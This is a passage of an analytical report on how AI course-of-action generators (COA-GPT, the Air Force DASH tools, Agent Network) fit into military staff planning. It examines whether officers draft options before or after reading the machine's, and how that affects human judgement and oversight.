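# Where AI course-of-action generators sit in military staff planning

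## How a staff develops options, and what it means to place a machine in the process

A course of action, or COA, is a candidate plan for accomplishing a military mission, detailed enough for a commander to compare it with others. Staffs normally write several, and the commander chooses one. COA generators are programs that propose courses of action from a description of the mission, the forces and the terrain. Most recent ones are built on large language models. One experimental example is COA-GPT, from the US Army's research laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes it as taking text and images from a commander and staff and returning a plan that they can correct. Armed forces that adopt such software must decide where it belongs in their planning procedures, and whether officers should write down their own ideas before or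 after they read the machine's.

Suppose a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, has orders to cross a defended river within two days. The operations officer has a laptop with a course-of-action generator that can draft three plans in about a minute. The officer could run it at once and share the results with the staff. Two planners could run it separately while everyone else sketches on the map. Or the staff could finish three plans of its own and only then use the software to look for faults in them. How the staff uses the software affects whether the officers begin with a blank map or with the software's plans already on it.

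### Who does the planning

A staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information, develop options and write orders for a commander. In a battalion or brigade, the executive officer runs the staff, and its numbered sections include S-2 for intelligence, S-3 for operations and S-4 for logistics. A headquarters may also form an operational planning team for a particular problem. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) defines this as a temporary group, drawn from the different sections, that analyses the mission, develops and compares courses of action, and recommends one to the commander.

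Larger headquarters keep permanent planners as well. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), reports that an Army division's plans cell has nine authorised posts. These include planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, fires and sustainment, but none for protection or for command and control. The numbers fall quickly at lower levels. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes battalion staffs in which lieutenants head the sections, and notes that combat often leaves a single planner to work out a complex operation. So "the staff's own options" may come from a long argument among specialists or from one lieutenant's sketch, and a machine's draft will probably influence the lieutenant more than it influences the specialists.

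### The seven steps

The Army's procedure is the military decision-making process, or MDMP, which Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* describes as an iterative method for understanding a situation, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. The governing manual is FM 5-0. Its 2022 edition, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production*, added the planning chapters of an older manual, and the Army issued another edition in November 2024. The podcast episode *FM 5-0 Writing Team Talks* (Breaking Doctrine, 2025) covers the changes, including when a staff should use the MDMP and when it should use a quicker method that adjusts an existing order. The seven-step sequence has remained through several such revisions and was already in the U.S. Army's *FM 101-5* (1997).

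The first step is receipt of mission, when an order arrives from higher headquarters or the commander anticipates one. The staff works out how much time it has, the commander gives initial guidance, and the staff issues a first warning order so that subordinate units can start preparing. Bridging engineers, for example, may begin to move before anyone knows where the brigade will cross the river.

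In mission analysis, the staff uses the higher order, the commander's guidance and the available intelligence to work out what the problem is. For a river crossing, the staff needs to know how many bridge sets the brigade has, which banks will bear the weight of a tank, and what is on the far side. This step produces a problem statement, a mission statement, a list of constraints and assumptions, the commander's intent and more specific planning guidance. The staff sends the essentials to subordinate units in a second warning order.

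COA development turns this material into options, each normally consisting of a sketch and a written statement of which unit does what, where and for what purpose. These options still lack detail. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable faults in the process, describes a single-page sketch that the staff must develop into a complete order in the time available. Units can require more detail at this point. Scott suggests that the S-4 give the location, task and trigger of every supply node, and that the S-3 produce a first synchronisation matrix, a table of units' actions over time.

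In COA analysis, or wargaming, officers play each option against the enemy's likely courses of action, working through action, reaction and counteraction. They might ask, for example, what the brigade does next if the enemy shells the bridge after one battalion is across. The staff finishes with corrected options, a fuller matrix and a list of points at which the commander must make a decision. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* has the same step, and its results include branches (variations on the plan for changed circumstances) and sequels (operations that follow it).

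In COA comparison, the staff uses the wargame's results to score the surviving options against agreed criteria, then recommends one. In COA approval, the commander accepts an option, alters it or sends the staff back to work, then issues final guidance and a third warning order. In orders production, the staff expands the approved option into the order that subordinate units will carry out.

Headquarters that command several armed services follow the joint planning process in the joint manual JP 5-0. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* lists its steps as planning initiation, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis and wargaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and plan or order development. These match the Army's seven steps one for one. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) follows the same sequence but adds validation of the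 options to the comparison step. A finding about a tool used for COA development in an Army brigade therefore concerns a step that joint and allied headquarters also carry out, though the scale and the time available may be very different.

The order of the steps matters because each step uses the product of the one before. Harrell, drawing on the Army's observations of division exercises, reports that staffs often try to fit COA development and COA analysis into one meeting, and that this fails because analysis needs finished options. This dependence also means that anything a machine contributes early will reach every later product unless somebody catches it.

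### What an option must pass, and why there are several

Planners screen each option with five tests. A suitable option accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent. A feasible one is within the unit's time, space and resources, so a crossing that needs three bridge sets fails if the brigade has two. An acceptable option is worth its risk and likely losses. A complete one covers the operation from start to finish, including who does what, when and why. A distinguishable option differs in substance from the others, so crossing the same ford an hour later doesn't qualify. The Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* separates these tests from the commander's criteria, such as speed, a limit on casualties or ease of supply, which are for choosing among the options that pass.

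Four of the tests apply to each plan on its own. Distinguishability applies to the plans as a set, and it is the test most directly affected by whether officers write their plans before or after reading a generated one. Three generated plans may each be sound and still be versions of the same plan. The same can happen when officers write three plans after reading a generated one.

Staffs find this test hard to meet even without software. Brender's *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) offers a method that starts in mission analysis. The staff lists the threats, terrain and constraints that stand between the unit and its goal, many of which are already in the problem statement. It then writes down several general ways to counter each one. For instance, it might counter enemy air defences with artillery suppression or with a deception that draws the enemy's attention elsewhere. Each counter can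 become the core of a separate option. In Brender's view, a staff that can think of only one counter has restricted its options before COA development begins.

The usual reason for developing several options is that comparing them finds a better plan. Brender adds that a workable option the commander doesn't choose can become a branch plan, or a deception plan that the enemy will believe because the unit could have carried it out. Both uses require the unchosen options to be genuine. But Brender, who has taught the process, finds that staffs are used to producing "a directed COA (with two throwaways)", meaning the plan the commander already wanted and two fillers. This makes generators harder to judge. If staffs normally produce one real option and two fillers, a machine that supplies three mediocre but different plans might still widen the commander's choice, or it could supply fillers that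 look better.

Doctrine allows a commander short of time to direct a single course of action (COA), which the staff then develops and tests. Warrior Rising describes this abbreviated process as aiming for a satisfactory plan rather than the best one. Directing one option saves time. Harrell estimates that a properly manned division plans cell needs about two days for all the steps, and considers a complete run every day unrealistic, especially with multiple options. However, From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) argues that a directed COA works well only when the enemy acts as the plan assumes, and questions how easily such a plan can be adapted when the enemy or the unit's own capabilities change.

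A generator partly weakens the case for this exception. Drafting a second and third option would take almost no effort, but wargaming and comparing them would still take work, and Harrell's division staffs were already skipping that analysis.

### Step and order

Placing a generator in this process means stating both the step at which it is used and the order in which people and machine produce options. The two are easy to confuse, but a tool used early in the process does not necessarily produce the first option. An officer may use a language model heavily during mission analysis, on the first morning, while the staff still writes every option unaided. Another staff may not use a model until COA development on the second evening, but take its first idea from it before sketching any options of its own.

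Staff and machine can work in three orders. In machine-first planning, the staff sees the machine's options before writing down any of its own. In planning alongside, staff and machine work on the same step at the same time, separately or interactively. In machine-after planning, the staff writes down its own options first, and the machine then elaborates, tests or criticises them.

An option counts as committed only once somebody has recorded it in a form that others can check later, even if the record is just a rough sketch and two sentences. An officer who reads a generated plan and feels sure they were about to suggest the same ford may be right, but nobody can verify it. The rule also has to apply to each person who writes options, not just to the headquarters as a whole. If one planner runs the generator overnight and briefs the results at breakfast, the rest of the team is working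 machine-first, even if that planner drafted options beforehand.

Planning alongside a machine covers two situations that may affect people differently. In the first, officers draft options separately while the software runs, then pool the results, so the machine doesn't influence their drafts. In the second, they trade half-formed ideas with a chatbot, which does influence their options, and after an hour it may be impossible to tell who proposed what. Readers can't tell which situation an experiment tested if they learn only that people "worked with" a tool.

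The planning step limits the order in which staff and machine can contribute, but doesn't fully determine it. At COA development, all three orders are possible. At COA analysis, the software needs options to test, so a tool there will usually be machine-after, but only if people wrote those options. A program that wargames three plans from another program comes late in the process, yet the staff may not have set down any ideas of its own. With a directed course of action, the commander states an option before the staff or the machine begins, so software that fills in its timings is working after a human idea, although no staff officer has contributed one.

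Some tools fit these definitions poorly. A tool that only summarises, for example, reads the higher headquarters' order and drafts the problem statement, but proposes no plan. It is not machine-first under the definitions above, because there are no machine options to see, but its problem statement can still narrow the options the staff develops. Suppose it writes "the brigade must force a crossing at the northern ford before dawn", when the order required only that the brigade be on the far bank by then. That wording rules out the southern ford, the damaged railway bridge and a helicopter lift, and the staff may then write three options that differ only in how they use the northern ford. This would be expected from Brender's account of how options grow out of the problem statement.

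Whether the staff is working machine-first is best judged by what the summary contains. If the summary names a means that the higher order left open, it supplies part of an option, and the staff is working machine-first for that part. If it contains only tasks, limits and facts, the options are still the staff's own, though the machine has influenced them by what it left out. This is a matter of degree, because every problem statement narrows the options somewhat, including those that people write. A practical check is to give the original order to an officer who has not read the summary and see whether that officer proposes a crossing that the summary rules out.

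Software that critiques plans poses the opposite difficulty. Suppose the staff commits three plans to record, and the software finds that all of them depend on one vulnerable road and proposes a fourth that avoids it. This round is still machine-after, because the staff's three plans are on record and the commander can compare the fourth with them. But if the staff then returns to COA development, it writes its next options having seen the machine's plan, so the second round is machine-first for any new ideas. The labels therefore apply to individual rounds of planning, and a headquarters may go through both kinds in one afternoon.

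This matters in combat because, as Harrell stresses, the MDMP continues after a division publishes its base order, with smaller teams repeating it for each coming phase while the current one is under way. Each approved plan becomes part of the starting material for the next. A staff that writes its own options first can therefore keep them free of the machine's influence only in the first round. Once a generated plan has entered the cycle, the staff is working from material that the machine partly supplied.

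### Design, procedure and practice

Even when the planning step and the order of work are clear, the claim that a tool "comes after the planners" could mean that its makers designed it for that order, that a unit's rules require that order, or that officers follow it in practice.

Design concerns what the software permits. A program that returns nothing until the user enters a friendly course of action requires machine-after use. COA-GPT, as Gallitelli describes it, starts from the mission and needs no human option, so it permits a machine-first start, but a staff can still draft its own plans before running it. A blank chat window permits any order. Some systems, such as the Defense Innovation Unit's Thunderforge, span several steps, so a single label does not fit them.

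Procedure is what the headquarters has ordered, and national and allied doctrine leaves it a good deal of room to decide. NATO calls its planning policy prescriptive and its planning doctrine descriptive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes US joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgement paramount. Scott notes that the 2022 edition of FM 5-0 gives each step's outputs only in broad terms. He recommends that every unit write a pocket-sized planning procedure that names the participants, the products, and the tools for each phase, with the person responsible for each. A rule such as "no one opens the generator until three sketches are on the board" would fit well there. Scott also warns that many units never finish their procedure, or copy one just before a major exercise and never practise it.

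A procedure can also require a step without specifying whether it comes before or after the staff sees the machine's plan. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, calls for planning exercises with mandatory reflection phases to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Reflection after reading the machine's plan may well improve the checking, but it does not give the staff a plan of its own to check against unless the rules also require officers to write one beforehand.

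Practice is often looser than either. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, records that units short of time often omit steps. Harrell reports that recent divisions also tend to skip COA analysis, going straight from COA development to targeting. When a staff skips that analysis, it holds no wargame, so a critic designed for the wargame would go unused.

In the 2024–2025 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises and gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of them. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, studied its use through student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students were far more likely to use the tool in the early planning steps, especially mission analysis, than in the later ones. Those who kept using it reported better answers, though Chapa and Cantu suspect that this group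 was self-selecting. Students also used the tool more readily outside their own specialism. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener on it when playing a sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its output redundant. Officers with a question also asked colleagues at the same table instead of using the tool.

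Students used the tool in mission analysis out of habit and convenience, not because it was designed specifically for that step. Chapa and Cantu want to replace habit with templates that require teams to bring in AI output at fixed checkpoints, such as initial mission analysis, COA comparison and risk assessment. They also recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the machine's in every phase, which suggests that planners should write something down first, although Chapa and Cantu do not make that a rule. Their evidence cannot show whether the students did so, because usage data record when someone opened the tool, and so roughly at which step, but not what was already on the map.

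## Tools that draft the options first

A course-of-action generator can draft options before the staff does if all it needs from them is a description of the problem. The Marine students used their language model early because it was convenient, while several systems since 2024 have been designed to work in that order. The software produces options from the mission and the available data, and a person then reads them, corrects them or chooses among them. The systems differ considerably in how much planning is done before that person gets involved.

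### COA-GPT

The clearest published example is *COA-GPT*, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory presented at a NATO symposium in April 2024. They built it on existing OpenAI models, giving GPT-4 Turbo, or a version of GPT-4 that could read images, a set of standing instructions, some doctrine and a fixed format for its answers. Both models are now several generations old, so the program's scores are out of date, but its sequence of steps is still current.

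The user starts by entering a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units. In the published test, the mission was to move friendly forces east across a river over several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the top right corner of the map. The terrain description named four bridges and gave their coordinates. The unit list gave the type, side and position of every friendly and enemy unit. One version of the program also received a satellite image with the units drawn on it. Users can add planning assumptions and constraints, so the input may reflect some of the staff's thinking, but it does not include a friendly plan.

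The model receives standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's request. In the system prompt, Goecks and Waytowich wrote that the model's users are military commanders and that it should develop options "so they can iterate on them with you and pick their favorite one". This defines the commander's role, which is to supply the problem, decide how many options to request, and react to the options the model returns.

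The same prompt contains the doctrine, a few sentences naming six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It also requires an overview of each option explaining why it is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that planners apply. In that overview the model is justifying its own plan, but an officer in a hurry could easily mistake it for the result of a check.

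Each option has a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. The only two commands are to move to a point, fighting whatever the unit meets on the way, and to engage a particular enemy unit. The program draws the result as arrows on a map. The user selects an option, types corrections in ordinary English, receives a revised plan, and repeats this until satisfied. Goecks and Waytowich report that the first drafts take seconds and the whole exchange takes a few minutes.

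These options are less detailed than a staff's. Each unit keeps its one command until the battle ends or somebody issues a new plan, so a COA-GPT option has no phases, supply arrangements or decision points for the commander. COA-GPT also moves the commander's choice ahead of the wargaming. A staff following the MDMP wargames several options before the commander chooses one. With COA-GPT, the commander chooses and approves an option first, and the program then simulates only that option and reports the score and losses.

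Goecks and Waytowich tested the program in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that Army researchers had modified to represent a river crossing in a scenario called TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units faced seventeen enemy ones. The game's own software controlled the enemy, which defended three crossings from fixed positions while an aviation unit patrolled between them. A plan gained ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly loss or retreat.

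For each variant of the program, they generated five plans and ran each plan ten times. They note that the game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of the same plan give similar results. Each average is therefore little more reliable than one based on a single run of each plan.

Even before any human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The best earlier program had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn it. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below the mean of a human expert who played the scenario fifteen times. But all the COA-GPT variants lost more friendly units than the methods they were compared with, even after feedback, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT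 lost more units because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the other methods could change their orders throughout.

The expert also had that advantage, controlling the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, so the 3.4% gap is between a fixed plan and live play. Nobody in the experiment wrote a course of action by hand, so the result can't show how a generated plan compares with one written by a staff.

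The "human feedback" in the test was two fixed sentences, which Goecks and Waytowich used for every plan to keep the comparison fair. The first was an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to one named bridge and split everything else except the aviation into two groups, which would advance on the enemy's two artillery units. Together, the sentences assigned a task to every unit in the friendly force, which had two aviation units, one scout and thirteen other units.

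Mean scores rose with each round of feedback, and the spread of scores narrowed. This is good evidence that the model could carry out a human plan expressed in words, but weaker evidence that people can improve a machine's plan by reading and correcting it, because the feedback was the same whatever the plan contained. Giving every plan the same feedback may also explain the narrower spread. Goecks and Waytowich attribute variation in the scores to differences among the generated plans, and five plans given the same detailed instructions are likely to perform more alike.

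No staff took part in the test. Goecks and Waytowich conclude that collaboration between COA-GPT and commanders allows "the exploration of a broader range of operational possibilities", but they measured only score and casualties. They did not test whether an officer who has read the program's plan for a crossing then thinks of a different one, such as a feint at one bridge and an attack at another. That would require officers working with and without the program, and a measure of how much their options differed.

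The test also revealed little about how much the model's options vary, because the experiment requested only one course of action, even though the system prompt calls for options that differ significantly. Goecks and Waytowich leave showing commanders several options for future work. They add that the method could fit any established workflow, but they did not test one in which the staff writes its own plans first.

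### Where later designs admit a person

In 2024 the US government also invited small businesses to propose ways of automating COA development for battalions. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues looked at whether Palantir's commercial AIP platform could do the job. They fine-tuned a model on manuals and other military documents, then tried it on tactical scenarios written by senior military professionals.

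The tool produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent outputs and was hard to integrate with other systems. Its most notable weakness was graphics, so a staff using a tool like this would still have to draw the sketch that goes with each option. Drawing it would make an officer work out where each company goes and might expose a mistake, but the officer would be sketching an option the tool had generated.

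Commercial suppliers have offered similar products. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of legal and moral risks in military language models, lists several, including Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 and released in November 2024. The study gives Defense Llama's uses as COA generation, analysis of adversaries and strategic planning. This list doesn't show whether planners should sketch their own options before using the tool, so a unit that bought it would have to decide that for itself.

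A South Korean design would also automate the steps before and after COA development. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software that would carry out mission analysis, develop the options, wargame them and select the best. They come from the country's defence ministry, its defence research agency and a university. They leave testing the design in simulation to later work.

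The process starts with the order from higher headquarters and reports from sensors. A language model extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints from the order. Other models analyse the terrain and map enemy positions. Where sensors have not found an enemy unit, a generative model estimates its position from the enemy's doctrine and the terrain. For example, if the doctrine puts artillery behind high ground, the model searches for a suitable hill. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

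The system then generates friendly options from the routes, the enemy positions and the forces available. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a battalion that has to secure a hill and a road. They assert that current technology can generate "all possible" options if the data on routes, enemy positions and forces is good enough, but they don't demonstrate this. A wargaming model then plays the friendly options against the enemy's most likely course of action. The system compares the options by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends one.

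The commander and staff enter at this last stage, when they see the predicted outcomes through an interface. It should show how the system reached each result, in which phase an option gained or lost its advantage, and what may need adjusting. Park and colleagues insist that final authority stay with human commanders, and they reject full autonomy for now on technical and ethical grounds. They also want explanations throughout the system, so that a diligent staff could trace a recommendation back to the mission analysis.

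The commander still chooses the course of action in this design, but from options that software has generated, tested and ranked. The design also automates at least one earlier judgement. Park and colleagues define implied tasks as those the commander judges necessary to carry out the order, but their architecture has a language model extract them from the order's text. If the model lists securing a particular road as an implied task, every option it generates will probably include securing that road. The wargame will not expose the assumption, because all the options share it.

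Park and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that a faulty mission analysis is likely to produce flawed options, and they want more precision there than at any other stage. A more accurate model would make fewer factual mistakes, but it would help little where the order leaves a choice open and two competent officers would choose differently, because officers take part only after the model's choice has shaped every option.

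With COA-GPT, a person gets involved a few seconds after the first draft, while the plan is still rough and one sentence can change it. In the South Korean design, a person gets involved after a complete planning cycle. An officer who then wanted to propose a different crossing would be comparing an untested idea with options that already have success rates. The officer could ask the system to wargame the new idea, but Park and colleagues describe no step that requires anyone to propose one.

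### The Air Force's decision sprints

Serving officers and enlisted airmen have tried comparable tools in a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and a military team of programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside the people who will use them. Most of these users are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Their problems arrive without warning and need an answer within minutes, so their work is much faster and narrower than a brigade staff's.

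The Air Force divides this work into small decisions and builds a separate tool for each. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, defines the three that the 2025 experiments covered. If an enemy radar comes on, one tool recommends possible responses, such as jamming or destroying it. Another ranks the aircraft, weapons and other capabilities that could carry out each response. The third, called "Generate Battle COAs", takes each pairing of response and capability and adds the support it needs for the length of the mission, such as refuelling aircraft. A battle COA is thus a worked-out answer to one problem in a battle, whereas a headquarters uses the term COA for a plan that covers its whole mission.

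In July 2025, DASH-2 tested the ranking of weapons against targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the machines generated thirty times as many options as teams without them. That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than any battle manager could read in the average of three minutes for each.

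A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the wargame and described the process in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). When a tasking appeared, the software ranked the available weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list. This is a simple form of machine-first planning. It makes the ranking more important than the total number of options, because a battle manager is unlikely to consider an option in 200th place.

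Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force's battle management programme, told reporters that the machines' additional options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he describes the errors as subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War says the software is as accurate as people, and that a single correction would have raised one tool's valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

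Those two accounts are compatible. A machine that makes mistakes as often as a person but produces thirty times as many options will produce about thirty times as many bad ones. If about 70% of a tool's solutions are valid, a set of 300 will include about 90 faulty ones, and finding the fault in a plausible solution takes expertise. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". He also blamed the mistakes on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every relevant factor, and expected later tools to make fewer.

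The reported speed gains differ. Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the machines produced ten in about eight seconds, which Breaking Defense calculated as 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Both figures come from the same event, so they must measure different things. Claude was also using "courses of action" loosely, since the tools in DASH-2 matched weapons to targets and did not build a supported plan around each match.

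Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, he automatically thought of one type of reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He saw the matching tool as a way to generate choices "that you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". In this case, the tool's list would widen what an officer considers because it includes options from outside the service where the officer's habits were formed.

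His example is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the software. The organisers had put Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities into the scenario, and several battle managers told DefenseScoop that this had made them aware of new options. A printed list of the same capabilities might have had some of the same effect. To measure the software's effect separately, the organisers would have needed to include battle managers who had the list but not the tool.

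In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to battle COAs. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, as did six companies and a military team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

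If a tool is faster and twice as likely to produce a workable plan, there is a strong reason to let it draft first, at least when time is short. But Ohlund listed several qualifications in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% figure had prepared its data thoroughly, putting all the figures into a common form, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into something its software could use. A headquarters that bought the tool would need somebody to do this for each new operation. The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the human figure describes typical performance.

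The problems were outside most participants' experience. Some were ordinary Air Force tasks, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield was damaged. Others involved a strange electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Henley gives one success rate for people across all the problems, so readers can't tell whether they did better on the airstrikes they knew how to plan.

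The organisers also deliberately put the human participants under pressure, hurrying them to solve several problems in an hour. People and machines had received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of missile and jammer performance. Many of the people forgot or misremembered what they had read, but the software did not. In a real operations centre, the participants would have used familiar networks with data they already knew. The experiment used unclassified substitutes because that data is classified and getting new software approved for it could have taken months.

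Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. The times of 19 minutes and one minute cover only that step, so the saving over the whole sequence could be much smaller. A staff would still have to check the plan, coordinate it with the other units and issue it.

The 97% and 48% figures from DASH-3 also measure only the quality of a machine's unedited draft, because they come from a comparison in which people and machines each produced plans for the same problems. Participants described building on the machine's drafts. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had begun as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that the AI gave the crew "a solid starting point to build from".

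An officer who builds on a machine's draft produces a third kind of plan, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives a success rate for it. The officer might fill in the missing fifth and end up with a better plan than either could produce alone, but might equally damage a sound plan or polish an approach that should have been discarded. Nguyen's words also suggest that someone who treats a draft as a foundation will spend the available minutes improving that approach and may never look for another.

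DASH-2 came closer to testing joint work. Developers first watched crews operate without software, then built tools to help them, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools. The organisers measured speed, quantity and quality, but they could have learned more about the effect of seeing the tool's options first by having some crews write down an option before the ranked list appeared. This would have taken a minute or two per problem. They could then have counted how often the list changed a crew's choice and checked whether the change was for the better.

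The Air Force says it aims to give the machine more of the early work. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund explains that a human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human on the loop receives recommendations the computer has already sorted and put in order, then makes some final decisions. He presents the experiments as progress from the first role towards the second. Officials often offer a human "in the loop" as a safeguard, but in Ohlund's usage a person can make every final decision without contributing to the options.

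An experiment in May 2026 took this further by joining the three tools into one workflow. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how each simulation ran software from three teams in sequence, while a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. One captain said a single tasking had taken the crew 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. By then the crews had also had a week's practice, and the developers had been changing the software in response to their comments, so the gain is not due to automation alone.

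Ohlund told DefenseScoop that battle managers, like other staff officers, have to assemble the options a general chooses from. He wants computers to do this instead, so that the right commander gets the best possible "menu of decisions". Few, if any, officials have endorsed machine-first planning more directly. This approach also changes the staff's role. In the May experiment, Henley reports, airmen and members of the Space Force served as expert evaluators who looked for faults in the software's logic and reported them to the developers sitting behind them.

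That kind of evaluation depends on knowledge that officers have so far gained by doing the planning themselves. The battle managers of 2026 had that knowledge, but their successors would have fewer chances to gain it on the job under Ohlund's arrangement. Exercises without the software could make up the difference.

The series has since turned to other questions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force officer led the crew in the latest event, which finished in September 2026. The organisers wanted to know whether decision problems are similar in air and space operations, and whether their way of buying software works. They also collected data on workload. The laboratory's lead for the experiment said that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources, which would help a crew under pressure. However,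 workload scores don't measure whether the crew uses those resources to think of another option.

### Agent Network and options that nobody requested

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network, a programme to give commanders options from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir, whose software already supports the department's Maven Smart System, and a newer company, Lumbra.

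The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". According to the department, the network does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

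"Options" here could mean target options or courses of action. A target option proposes what to strike, and perhaps with which weapon and when. A course of action sets out how a whole force will accomplish its mission. For a brigade crossing a river, "hit the artillery battery behind the northern ford with rockets tonight" is a target option. A course of action would say where the brigade will cross, which battalion goes first and how fuel will reach the far bank. The same strike could appear in several courses of action, or in none if the brigade decided to cross out of the battery's range.

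Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* presents the announcement as being about targeting, and so does most of the department's own text. But Perez reports for the technology news site MeriTalk that the agents are also meant to recommend courses of action and support operational planning, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The CDAO gives the programme's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The department has described fast target options most fully, so its promise of options within seconds is best read as a claim about targeting rather than complete campaign plans.

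Target options can still affect a staff's plans. An officer who develops a course of action with four proposed strikes already on the screen may build the plan around them, and give less thought to deceiving the enemy or going around them. The risk is greater in headquarters short of time. The divisions in Harrell's study were already going straight from COA development to targeting, and a steady supply of ready-made targets would make that shortcut more attractive.

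Agent Network also changes when the machine's work begins. COA-GPT starts only when an officer types in a mission, and even the South Korean architecture starts only when an order arrives from higher headquarters. Agents that scan continuously can produce an option before anyone on the staff knows there is something to plan for. A commander who wanted officers to think first would have to withhold the machine's options, perhaps for ten minutes after each alert, and accept that delay in a programme promoted mainly for its speed.

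To hold them back, the headquarters would also need to know which agents are running and where their output goes. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices are now deploying agents and letting people build their own, and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

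## Tools that work alongside the planners

Many planners have access to a language model but no rule about whether people or software should produce the first option. Staff can then work alongside the software on the same planning step in three ways. In parallel teams, one group plans by hand while another uses software on the same problem, and neither sees the other's work until the end. In consultation at will, each planner decides when to consult the software. With fixed checkpoints, the headquarters sets the points at which staff must bring in the software's output.

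These arrangements differ in how much of the tool's output planners see before writing their own courses of action, and this difference matters most for the staff's options. Planners working by hand in a parallel team have seen none of it, while those working between checkpoints have seen whatever the earlier checkpoints produced. When planners consult the tool at will, each may have seen different output, and the headquarters may not know who saw what.

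### Parallel teams

The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers in staff work, had two teams of students do the same mission analysis in parallel. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there, describes the experiment. Fourteen students analysed a scenario by hand, using Army doctrine, the higher headquarters' order and the commander's guidance, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents to do the same job on Vantage, a Palantir data platform.

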